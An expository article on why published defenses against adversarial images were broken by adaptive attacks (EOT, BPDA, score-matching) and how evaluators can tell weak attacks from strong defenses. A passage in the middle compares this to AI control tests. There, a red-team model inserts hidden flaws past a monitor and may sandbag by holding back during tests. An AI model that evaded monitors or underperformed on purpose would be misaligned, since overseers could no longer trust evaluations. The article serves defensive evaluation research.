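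Xie and colleagues did consider an attacker who knew about the randomness. They wrote that attacking all the arrangements at once was "computationally impossible" and might not converge, so their strongest attacks targeted 21 fixed arrangements. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack reduced accuracy on those 21 to 0.6%. When the defense drew new arrangements at random, accuracy on the same pictures was 62.9%, because many of the changes the attack had found worked only on the arrangements it had targeted. A cruder, single-step attack worked better on new arrangements, reducing accuracy to 32.8%, the lowest figure for that network.

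The defense also came second of 107 entries in a public competition at the end of 2017, where it classified 92.4% of the altered pictures correctly. Every entry faced the same 156 attacks.

An attacker doesn't have to try all 12,528 arrangements. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, looks for a change that works on average. If $T$ is the distribution from which the defense draws its random transformation $t$, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a sample of $n$ draws can estimate it:

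$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The estimate's error depends on how much the gradients vary and how many of them the attacker samples. The total number of arrangements hardly matters, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. The attacker also draws a new sample at every step, so the search can't settle on a change that works for only a few arrangements.

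With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and made the network output their chosen wrong label for every picture. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the picture in ten out of ten trials. Their changes were also smaller, at most about eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with ten for the attack that left accuracy at 32.8%.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The randomness there comes from the camera's position, but EOT also applies directly to defenses that randomize the network itself. One such defense, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step and fixed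 a numerical problem reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

More varied randomness makes the average harder to estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that Barrage of Random Transforms, a defense that chains together random picks from 25 kinds of image change, has varied enough randomness to be robust. But the EOT attacks in the results they cite averaged only 10 or 40 samples per step. An attack that fails with 40 samples might succeed with 4,000, so these results are weak evidence that the defense works.

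### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defenses clean a picture by running a network many times, feeding each result into the next run. The gradient then has to pass back through every run, and it can shrink or grow so much that it is little use to an attacker. If each of 100 runs shrinks it by a tenth, less than 0.003% is left at the end, and if each makes it a tenth larger, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

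PixelDefend hindered attacks without being robust. It uses a generative model, which estimates how probable a picture is, to replace each input with a more probable picture nearby. Its designers dismissed attacks that differentiate through this whole process because the gradients vanish and the computation is heavy. But the replacement is close to the original, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the replacement step on the backward pass, and accuracy fell from the claimed 46% to 9%.

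Another way around the problem is a change of variables, or reparameterization. If a defense computes $f(g(x))$ and $g$ is the long cleaning process, the attacker looks for a simpler, differentiable function $h$ whose outputs are already clean:

$$x=h(z),\qquad g(h(z))=h(z)\ \text{ for all } z$$

Then $f(g(h(z)))$ equals $f(h(z))$, the cleaning process drops out, and the attacker searches over $z$ instead of over pictures.

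Defense-GAN, which the re-tests covered on handwritten digits, comes with a ready-made $h$. It contains a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. For each input, the defense searches for the generated picture closest to it and classifies that one instead. Its designers had run an attack back through this search. Even with no limit on the size of the changes, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time against their strongest model, which suggests that it was broken, since no defense can stop an attacker who has no limit. Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's own pictures instead:

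$$\min_z\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated picture close to the original $x$. The second, weighted by $c$, is low when the classifier misclassifies the generated picture. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. This attack found an adversarial example for every digit, with changes 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network.

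These pictures would defeat a version of Defense-GAN that always finds the closest generated picture. The actual defense searches imperfectly, and it often changed the attacker's pictures enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded on 45% of digits. The attack may have failed on the other 55% because the cleaning process is inaccurate, and it isn't clear that the defense would withstand a better attack on those digits.

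### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) designed a defense meant to withstand these techniques, which were already public. They thought adversarial examples might be impossible to eliminate without losing accuracy, and proposed making them "evasive rather than eliminated". They set out to mask the gradient so thoroughly that nobody could recover it.

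Their defense changes a network's activation function, which decides what each layer passes on to the next. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. The new function keeps only the $k$ largest numbers in the layer:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $k$ is 2 and a layer computes 3.0, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.5. It passes on 3.0, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third number to 2.02, the layer passes on 3.0, 0, 2.02 and 0. The next layer receives a very different signal, which values it keeps may change too, and the network's output jumps.

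Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer such jumps are dense around every picture. The jumps are sparse with respect to the network's weights, so training still works. The researchers knew of no smooth approximation that would allow a BPDA attack. If someone found one, they argued, it would have to replace a step in every layer, and the errors would soon add up.

In Xiao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with the new function was 50.7% accurate under the most effective of several attacks, compared with 43.6% for the same kind of network with ReLU. (Tramèr and colleagues give the claimed accuracy as 50.0%.) The defended network was 73.4% accurate on adversarial examples made on a different network. Xiao and colleagues concluded that white-box attacks were the stronger threat and that their defense had reduced that threat.

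Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard search for 400 steps instead of the 20 to 40 used in the original tests. The loss jumped up and down rather than rising steadily, and the search seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the network's scores as they moved a picture a very short way in a random direction. The scores stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again. Nearly all the change happened in the jumps, but the gradient at any one point described only the flat stretch around that point.

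So they measured the slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, their attack estimated the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations of the picture, typically about as large as the changes the threat model allowed. Averaging smooths out the jumps. Accuracy dropped from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training, and from 13.1% to 0% without it. The attack didn't need a good stand-in for every layer, so Xiao and colleagues may still have been right that nobody could build one.

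The defense also made adversarial training less effective. The ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy under attack in the designers' tests, although nobody ran the 20,000-sample attack on it. As with thermometer encoding, the defended network had trained against an attack that the defense had weakened.

### What the original tests had measured

In all of these cases, the designers tested their defense with an attack that lacked the information it depends on, so the attack failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

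This was known before most of these defenses appeared. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) warned that attackers can get past any defense that interferes with the search for adversarial examples but leaves the model's wrong predictions in place, by making the examples on a substitute model with usable gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, such an attack succeeded up to 71.25% of the time against a model made robust to small changes. It stopped working against a model made robust to changes twice as large, so at least in that experiment, the attack could be used to distinguish masked gradients from real robustness.

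But attacks that use substitute models can't reliably show whether a defense is robust. The 73.4% for k-Winners-Take-All came from such an attack, and the true figure was close to zero. Tramèr and colleagues note that these attacks usually need a substitute very similar to the defended model, and that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. An attack with access to the gradient is stronger than one without it only if the gradient is useful, but Xiao and colleagues had treated it as automatically stronger.

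Hiding the gradient does make attacks take more computation. Against k-Winners-Take-All, an attack of 100 steps with 20,000 perturbations each uses two million perturbed copies per picture. Athalye and colleagues argue that taking ten seconds to break instead of one doesn't make a defense more robust. That seems right for the claims these papers made, which put no limit on the attacker's computing time. A defender could instead claim that a successful attack requires a certain amount of computation, but would then have to find the attack that requires the least, which is as hard as finding the worst-case picture. The effort required also tends to fall once someone publishes a method. For example, BPDA with the identity function takes only a few lines of code.

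A masked gradient doesn't prove that a defense is weak, either. The defended model may be fragile, as most of these models were, or reasonably robust, and nobody can tell which until an attack has a usable signal to guide its search.

### An analogy for language models

The comparison with AI control is only an analogy, because there may be no gradient to hide when the attacker is a language model. In a control evaluation, a red-team model might be told to insert a harmful flaw into a program without a monitor noticing. The attack depends on the model's skill and its willingness to try, much as an image attack depends on the gradient. If the model lacks either, the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

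Suppose a red-team model gets 100 such tasks. It refuses 60, and in 35 more it writes a flaw so clumsy that the program doesn't run. In the last five it writes a working flaw, and the monitor catches them all. The attack success rate is 0%, and a results table might show the monitor stopping 100 attacks out of 100. But the monitor was tested on only five working flaws. A monitor that misses close to half of all working flaws would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty.

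The remedies resemble BPDA in that they restore a signal to the attacker without changing the safeguard. An evaluator can retrain the red-team model so that it stops refusing, give it examples of flaws that work, or let it see which attempts the monitor caught.

Weak attacks are in one way harder to fix when the attacker is a language model. Thermometer encoding blocked gradients at a particular step in the defense, so an evaluator could find that step in the code and replace it with a differentiable approximation. No formula can make up for a model's reluctance or lack of skill as an attacker. The model might also hold back during the test and try harder later, a problem that gradient-based attacks don't have.

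## Why authors' own adaptive attacks fell short

The designers of k-Winners-Take-All knew about BPDA and attacked their own defense before publishing it. By 2020 most people who proposed a defense had tried an adaptive attack on it and reported that the attack failed. Other researchers then broke these defenses with methods that were already public.

### The order of moves

An attack is adaptive only if the attacker designs it after the defender has stopped changing the defense. If the defender changes it again, Athalye and colleagues require a new attack designed against the new version. They compare the final attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which researchers set aside and use once, at the end. Someone who keeps adjusting a model until it does well on the test data no longer knows how well it will do on other data. Similarly, a defender who keeps patching a defense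 until one attack fails learns little about whether the defense will stop others.

Running well-known attacks with their usual settings isn't enough to test a defense. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned those attacks to the defenses that existed at the time, so a new defense may stop them by accident. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Goodfellow's staircase, for example, stops projected gradient descent but provides no protection.

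Moving second helps an attacker only if they know what the defender did. Tests of defenses therefore let the attacker know everything but a small secret. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it for military ciphers in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply it even when the attacker has no copy of the model. A defender may reasonably assume that the weights stay private, but not that nobody will find out how the defense works.

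They set two conditions on anything the defender keeps secret. It must be easy to replace, so that the defender can quickly generate a new secret if the old one leaks, and it must be impossible to extract by querying the system. A defense may draw fresh random numbers for each picture, provided the attacker knows their distribution, but it may not add the same fixed list of random numbers to every output. An attacker who expects the scores 2, 5 and 1 and sees 2.3, 4.9 and 1.6 can subtract to find the secret list, which is 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. AI-Guardian's secret pattern could also be extracted.

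Researchers still write threat models this way. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defense's prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and gets up to ten rounds of queries to refine the attack.

Kerckhoffs's principle limits what evaluators may hide from the attacker, but evaluators can also give the defense too much information. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests to a language model. With the same attack and prompts, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four test conditions or none, depending on which text the evaluators let it read. A stronger attack would not have exposed the mistake of letting the guardrail read too much.

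### Thirteen defenses, re-tested

Adaptive testing spread quickly. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no designers did it in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. These figures show the trend only roughly because they come from differently chosen sets of papers. "Nearly all" also slightly overstates it, since they note that three of the papers on the thirteen defenses contained no adaptive analysis.

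Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses for variety. For each one, they read the paper and the code, wrote down guesses about why the original attack might have failed, tested them and built a better attack. They needed no new techniques and concluded that the problem was "methodological rather than technical". Twelve of the thirteen design teams confirmed the results, and the other didn't reply.

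The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 that state accuracy under both attacks, apart from k-Winners-Take-All.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy, designers' attack | Accuracy, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Many two-way classifiers jointly spell out a code for each category | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Several networks, trained to differ in their wrong guesses | 48.4% | 0% |
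| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Training pulls each category toward a fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| EMPIR | Networks of different numerical precision vote | 13.5% (ε = 0.1) | 1.5% (ε = 0.031) |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other pictures | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and rebuilds the picture | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net plus adversarial training | As above | 50% | 32% |
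| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with a separate classifier | One detector per category checks the classifier's answer | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | The highest-scoring detector decides | 55% | 37% |

Some defenses kept some of their accuracy under attack. Mixup inference added almost nothing to the adversarially trained network it was built on, but that network was still robust, scoring 42.5% by itself. ME-Net's training method also seems to help a little. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked its classifier without the pixel-dropping step, they couldn't get accuracy below 10%. Their goal was to show that the reported figures were wrong, which didn't require reducing accuracy to 0%.

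They try to keep every attack simple, because a simple attack that fails is easier to diagnose. Beyond that, they group what worked into six themes, given here as advice to an attacker:

1. Attack the whole defense. One team used a filter to protect against attackers who change only a few pixels. They made adversarial examples for the bare classifier, then checked whether the filter removed the changes. When Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the filter and classifier together, it had to change a median of 14.8 pixels in a handwritten digit. An undefended model takes about 15.
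2. Find the part that matters. A defense based on generative models used three networks to compute four terms for each category. Only one term differed much between categories, and an attack on that term alone reduced accuracy below 5%.
3. Pick an objective that makes the search easier. Aiming at each wrong label in turn often works better than pushing away from the right one. So does copying the network's internal response to an ordinary picture from another category.
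4. Check that the objective tracks success, so that a better value always means the attack is closer to working.
5. Try different search methods, and run each for long enough.
6. If the defense includes adversarial training, train it against a strong attack. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network over 40%.

### The Odds are Odd

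*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), one of the thirteen, shows especially clearly how a reasonable adaptive attack can miss. It proposed detecting adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture and measuring how the classifier's scores change. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann reasoned that an attacker's change is finely tuned, so noise partly undoes it and moves the scores back toward the true label. Noise has no such consistent effect on an ordinary picture. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, their detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples made by projected gradient descent and flagged under 1% of ordinary pictures.

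Write $z(x)_i$ for the raw score of category $i$, and $y$ for the category the classifier predicts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the detector computes how much noise $\delta$ helps a rival category $i$ against $y$, on average:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\big(z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big)-\big(z(x)_i-z(x)_y\big)\Big]$$

It rejects the picture if the result is above a threshold for any rival. Tramèr and colleagues split the formula into two terms:

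$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z(x)_y-z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

The term $s_2$ is the predicted category's lead over the rival before any noise. The term $s_1$ is the rival's average lead after noise, which is negative as long as the prediction survives. To get past the detector, an attacker has to keep the sum small. Here are some invented numbers, with a rejection threshold of 3:

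| Picture | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −9 | 10 | 1 | Accepted |
| Projected gradient descent | −20 | 40 | 20 | Rejected |
| Smallest-change attack | 5 | 1 | 6 | Rejected |
| Projected gradient descent, averaged over noise | −30 | 40 | 10 | Rejected |
| Scores matched to an ordinary picture, averaged over noise | −9 | 10 | 1 | Accepted |

Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss until the network is far more confident in the wrong label than it ever is about an ordinary picture, so $s_2$ is too large. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it stops just past the boundary between two labels. This keeps $s_2$ small, but a little noise pushes the picture back over the boundary, so $s_1$ is too large.

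Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. At each step, their attack averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the picture, a method Carlini and Wagner had used in 2017 against a different randomized detector. Detection fell to 71.4%, with false alarms on 4.5% of ordinary pictures. They also tried following the gradient through the detection test, but averaging worked better. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defense couldn't evade it. But averaging over noise only lowers $s_1$, and the attack was still maximizing the network's confidence in the wrong label, so $s_2$ stayed abnormally large.

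Tramèr and colleagues changed what the attack was aiming for. They picked an ordinary picture $x_t$ from another category and altered the original, within the same limit, until its scores matched:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The network was then about as confident in the wrong label as it would be in the label of a normal picture. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered pictures, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. Averaging over noise as well cut detection to 0%, below the false alarm rate on ordinary pictures. Roth and colleagues had used the same averaging, but with an objective that drove up the network's confidence.

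A second team had broken the detector in much the same way within months of its publication. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) altered pictures so that their scores, with and without noise, matched the averages for ordinary pictures. Detection fell to 2.2% or less, even with 5% false alarms allowed. They then trained a new detector on these altered pictures, and it caught 62.7% of them. A new attack aimed at that detector cut detection to 1.7%. They also trained a detector over many rounds, with fresh attacks in each, and it caught 2.9% of the attacks made after training ended. A designer who had stopped at 62.7% would have reported an accurate detection rate, but for an attack that informed attackers would no longer use.

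Both teams attacked ordinary classifiers. Matching another picture's scores is much harder on an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues think their attack would probably fail there. They leave open whether the detector would be useful in that setting.

### Combining attacks picture by picture

Even a designer with several good attacks can combine their results wrongly. Suppose that, out of ten pictures, attack A fools the model on pictures 1 to 5 and attack B fools it on pictures 6 to 10. A results table with one row per attack shows 50% accuracy under each, and a designer who reports the worst row claims 50% robust accuracy. But an attacker can use A on the first five pictures and B on the rest, which reduces accuracy to 0%.

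Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies picture $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if not. For $n$ pictures,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a}c_a(x)\ \le\ \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}c_a(x).$$

The left side is the average result when the best attack is chosen for each picture, while the right side is the average result of the single best attack overall. Robust accuracy is a worst case for each picture, so Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both tell designers to report the left side. Carlini et al. add that the two figures are often very close in practice.

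Running more attacks helps less when the attacks are similar. The original evaluation of the ensemble-diversity defense used many attacks, but several were near-copies of projected gradient descent and so tended to fail on the same pictures. Tramèr and colleagues first improved projected gradient descent itself. Tripling the step size cut the defense's accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%, and running the attack three times per picture cut it to 7%. They then switched to a method that starts from a badly distorted picture the model already gets wrong and moves toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few more runs on the remaining pictures reduced it to zero.

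Defenses that use randomness need more careful evaluation, because the model may misclassify a picture by chance. The generative-model defense misclassified between 5% and 10% of unaltered pictures. At a 10% error rate, submitting the same unaltered picture twenty times gives an 88% chance of at least one error. Evaluators who accept any single error as a success will therefore often count an attack that does nothing as successful. One fix is to choose the best altered picture, then test it again with fresh randomness. Athalye and colleagues did roughly this when they required ten misclassifications out of ten.

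### Why the designers' tests were weak

Reuse of old attacks is the easiest explanation to document, since designers usually say where their attack came from. Roth and colleagues cited the recipe they followed. ME-Net's designers took BPDA from work on similar filters, where it had succeeded, but didn't average over the randomly dropped pixels at each step. Adding that average accounts for the whole drop from 35% to 15% in the table. Reuse continues with language-model defenses, whose designers Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found running generic attacks with no changes, as they report in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Tramèr and colleagues make a plausible guess that papers like their own are partly to blame. Such papers usually present the final attack and leave out the failed attempts, so readers learn a recipe but not how to find one.

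The best evidence that poor objectives matter comes from asymmetrical adversarial training, a defense whose designers, Tramèr and colleagues write, "seemed to have done everything right". In the version with a separate classifier, the classifier picks a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the picture. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the detectors except the one for the true label. If the classifier now labels the picture "truck" but the attack raises the "ship" detector's score, the objective improves but the "truck" detector still rejects the picture. Tramèr and colleagues aimed the classifier and its matching detector at the same wrong label, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Their attack also tried every wrong label in turn, so the better objective may not explain the whole drop. But this defense showed no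 sign of masked gradients, which rules out the most common alternative explanation. Tramèr and colleagues list a changed or corrected objective for seven of the thirteen defenses.

Some of the failures had more ordinary causes. The attack on the ensemble-diversity defense ran for only ten steps, which was far too few. For another of the thirteen defenses, the designers wrote their own version of projected gradient descent and left out the step that keeps only the sign of the gradient. Their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and 32% with another, though the two results usually differ by only a few percentage points. Designers could have caught many such errors themselves by planting adversarial examples and checking whether their attack found them. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), this check could have exposed eleven of thirteen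 weak published tests.

Designers also want their defenses to work, and one who breaks their own defense usually has nothing left to publish. The error-correcting-code defense looks like an example. Its designers reported almost 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every color value by half its full range. That is enough to turn any picture solid gray, leaving a classifier to guess among ten categories, so the result showed that the attack was broken. The designers instead cited the same accuracy curve as evidence that their defense did not mask gradients. That may have been wishful thinking, but someone with no stake in the result could have misread the curve too.

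A weak attack can only make a defense look better, so the fact that all the errors went in that direction isn't evidence of bias either. Selection alone could produce many bad published tests. Suppose a hundred teams each invent a worthless defense. Ninety attack it competently and abandon it, while ten make an honest mistake, see a high score and publish a paper. Every published test is then wrong, even though nobody cut corners. Nobody knows how much of the real record this explains, because abandoned defenses leave no papers to count.

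Publication pressure may also discourage designers from testing their own defenses thoroughly. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that reviewers hold defenses to a harder standard than attacks. If so, designers have a strong reason to submit results that show no weaknesses. The sixteen survey papers in Zhang's main sample cite 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers. But those counts don't measure how carefully anyone tests, and for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where the thirteen defenses appeared, they include slightly more defense papers than attack papers.

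A weak test was also unlikely to be exposed. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that researchers posted one paper re-testing old defenses for every ten proposing new ones. Still, the thirteen teams don't seem to have been hiding anything. All of them published their code or shared it on request, and Tramèr and colleagues used it to find many of the mistakes.

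## How to tell a weak attack from a strong defense

Readers can sometimes spot a weak attack from a paper's reported results, without running any code. In Xie and colleagues' own tests of their randomization defense, an iterative attack did worse than a cruder single-step attack. A well-run iterative attack should never do worse, because it can always stop after its first step, so something was wrong with theirs.

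### Warning signs in the results

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of this kind in 2018. They all follow from the fact that extra options never hurt an attacker who uses them properly. If $A$ and $B$ are sets of altered pictures, and $B$ contains everything in $A$, then

$$\min_{x'\in B}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\ \le\ \min_{x'\in A}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y].$$

Each side is 1 if the classifier $f$ gets every picture in the set right, and 0 if it gets any of them wrong. A larger set can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse. Giving the attacker more options therefore can't raise the true robust accuracy, and if the measured figure goes up, the search is at fault. The signs are:

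1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative search has probably got stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradient and run the black-box attack, so the gradient must be leading the search astray.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes fails on some pictures. This attacker may swap the cat for a photograph of real guacamole, so the success rate should be 100%.
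4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit.
5. A much larger limit doesn't raise the success rate. Accuracy may stay level over a short range, but it has to fall eventually.

A sign shows a fault in the attack but doesn't prove that the defense is weak. Athalye and colleagues also warned that the signs might not cover every case of masked gradients.

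A year later Carlini and colleagues, including Athalye, published a much longer checklist. Its most serious items guard against errors that can invalidate a robustness claim. Designers should state a precise threat model in which the attacker knows how the defense works, and run adaptive attacks against the whole defense. They should release the code and the trained model, list every setting of every attack, and report accuracy on unaltered pictures. If the defense rejects some inputs, they should also report how many ordinary pictures it rejects at each threshold. They should plot the attack's success against the size of the changes until it reaches 100%, and check picture by picture that no generic attack beats the adaptive one.

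A few quick experiments can help show whether an attack was too weak. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack stopped too early. On CIFAR-10, a white-box attack that can change each pixel by at most 8/255 usually finishes in fewer than 1,000 steps, and sometimes in fewer than 100, but Carlini and colleagues mention a case that took a million. If a defense relies on randomness, the designer can fix the random choice and attack that single version. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug.

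Carlini and colleagues call the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good evaluation, and its first item is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and one of the strongest defenses, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, doesn't satisfy them all. Each item is there because it would have exposed the flaw in some earlier broken defense. The list therefore records known mistakes, and Carlini and colleagues expected people to start making different ones.

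Some researchers still used the five signs as a test for defenses to pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defense that passes but still relies on masking. The defense, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained it on photographs in 100 categories, with a limit of 4/255. Adversarial training alone kept 50.94% accuracy under a ten-step attack, and one version of the noise appeared to raise that to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with that version fell to 44.50%, and every version they tried ended up less accurate than the network without noise.

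The signs of a weak attack probably did not appear here because the noise weakened all the usual attacks together. Accuracy was 71.24% under the single-step attack and 60.60% under the iterative one, so the iterative attack was still stronger, as expected. Comparing two attacks reveals a fault only if the fault weakens the stronger attack much more than the weaker one. Carlini and colleagues had noted that black-box attacks also do badly against randomized models.

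### Monitoring the attack as it runs

A more direct check is to watch what the attack does at each step. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents software that flags any of six faults in an attack and suggests a remedy for each.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
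| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more within a tiny distance of the picture | Average the loss over noise |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a different picture | Keep the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still improved the loss noticeably | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered picture fools a stand-in model but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
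| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on its changes | Change the loss |

An attack can find an adversarial example and still be counted as a failure because of an ordinary programming mistake called silent success. The four most used attack libraries implemented projected gradient descent, the standard search, so that it returned the last image it reached, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attack on the k-Winners-Take-All defense, it discarded a successful image in this way for 23% of inputs.

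Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven defenses, and every test set off at least one indicator of a failing attack. Tests they considered sound, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, set off none. The suggested remedies to the attacks reduced accuracy from 75% to 3% for one detector-based defense and from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All. Two indicators still went off for k-Winners-Take-All. They were right to, because a stronger attack was possible, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a network with that defense to 0.16%.

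The last indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues also attacked six robust models from leading venues, and on each one the unconstrained attack failed for some of the ten pictures they tried. They concluded that the published robustness figures were unreliable. But five of the six models are on RobustBench, and by April 2026 the leaderboard listed no attack that had brought any of these models' robust accuracy more than about 0.1 percentage points below the standard test's result. Perhaps nobody had tried hard enough, but for models this widely studied, it seems more likely that an attack can fail when any picture is allowed and still search a small region well.

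A defense may be weak even if no indicator goes off. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

These checks look for signs that an attack is faulty. A more demanding test is to run the attack on a problem known to have a solution. Carlini and colleagues had recommended trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, but only as a minor item on their checklist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Roland Zimmermann and three colleagues, turned this into a procedure called the binarization test. AI control has a counterpart to this test.

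Most image classifiers have many layers that turn a picture into a list of features, and a last layer that turns the features into a score for each category. The test replaces only the last layer, because a defense usually interferes with the attack in the feature layers.

For each test picture, the evaluator typically generates 999 randomly altered copies inside the epsilon limit and one copy at its edge. The evaluator computes the features of all these pictures and trains a new last layer to put the edge copy in one category and everything else, including the original, in another. If $f^*$ stands for the feature layers, $g$ for the new last layer, $x_c$ for the original picture and $x_b$ for the edge copy, then

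$$g(f^*(x_c))=0,\qquad g(f^*(x_b))=1,\qquad D(x_c,x_b)=\epsilon.$$

The edge copy is within the allowed distance and gets a different label from the original, so the evaluator knows that an adversarial example exists. If the new layer can't separate the pictures perfectly, the evaluator skips that original. The evaluator also rescales the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old layer's. Otherwise the modified model might lack a fault that the real defense has, such as the oversized scores that defensive distillation produces.

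The evaluator then runs the designers' attack on the modified model, changing as little of their code as possible. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a new last layer for each, and required the attack to find an adversarial example for at least 95% of them. An attack with a lower success rate has missed adversarial examples that were certainly there, so its failure against the real defense is poor evidence of robustness.

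A planted example can also be too easy to find. The evaluator checks for this by running a random search with roughly as many tries as the attack gets. If the random search usually succeeds too, passing the test means little. The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two categories closer to the planted example, which leaves fewer pictures on the example's side. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the attack never reaches that success rate, or does no better than random search, it fails the test.

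Detectors need an extra test, because an attack must both fool the classifier and avoid being flagged. In the regular test, the evaluator plants an example that the detector accepts. But the designers tuned the detector for the original categories, and it may reject almost nothing on the modified problem, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. In the inverted test, the evaluator reverses the detector's decisions and plants an example that it would normally reject, which means the attack must find a picture that gets the wrong label and that the original detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector can't adjust to this reversal, so it will usually fail at least one of the two tests.

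Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to the published evaluations of thirteen defenses, including six of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, but nobody had yet broken the other two.

One of these two was a 2021 defense by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Because of a bug in the code, the network kept updating some internal averages while the attack ran, so the model under attack kept changing. Zimmermann and colleagues stopped these updates and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted example, and the accuracy of the real defense fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

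The other was ML-LOO, a detector. Its designers' attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the features of an ordinary picture scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

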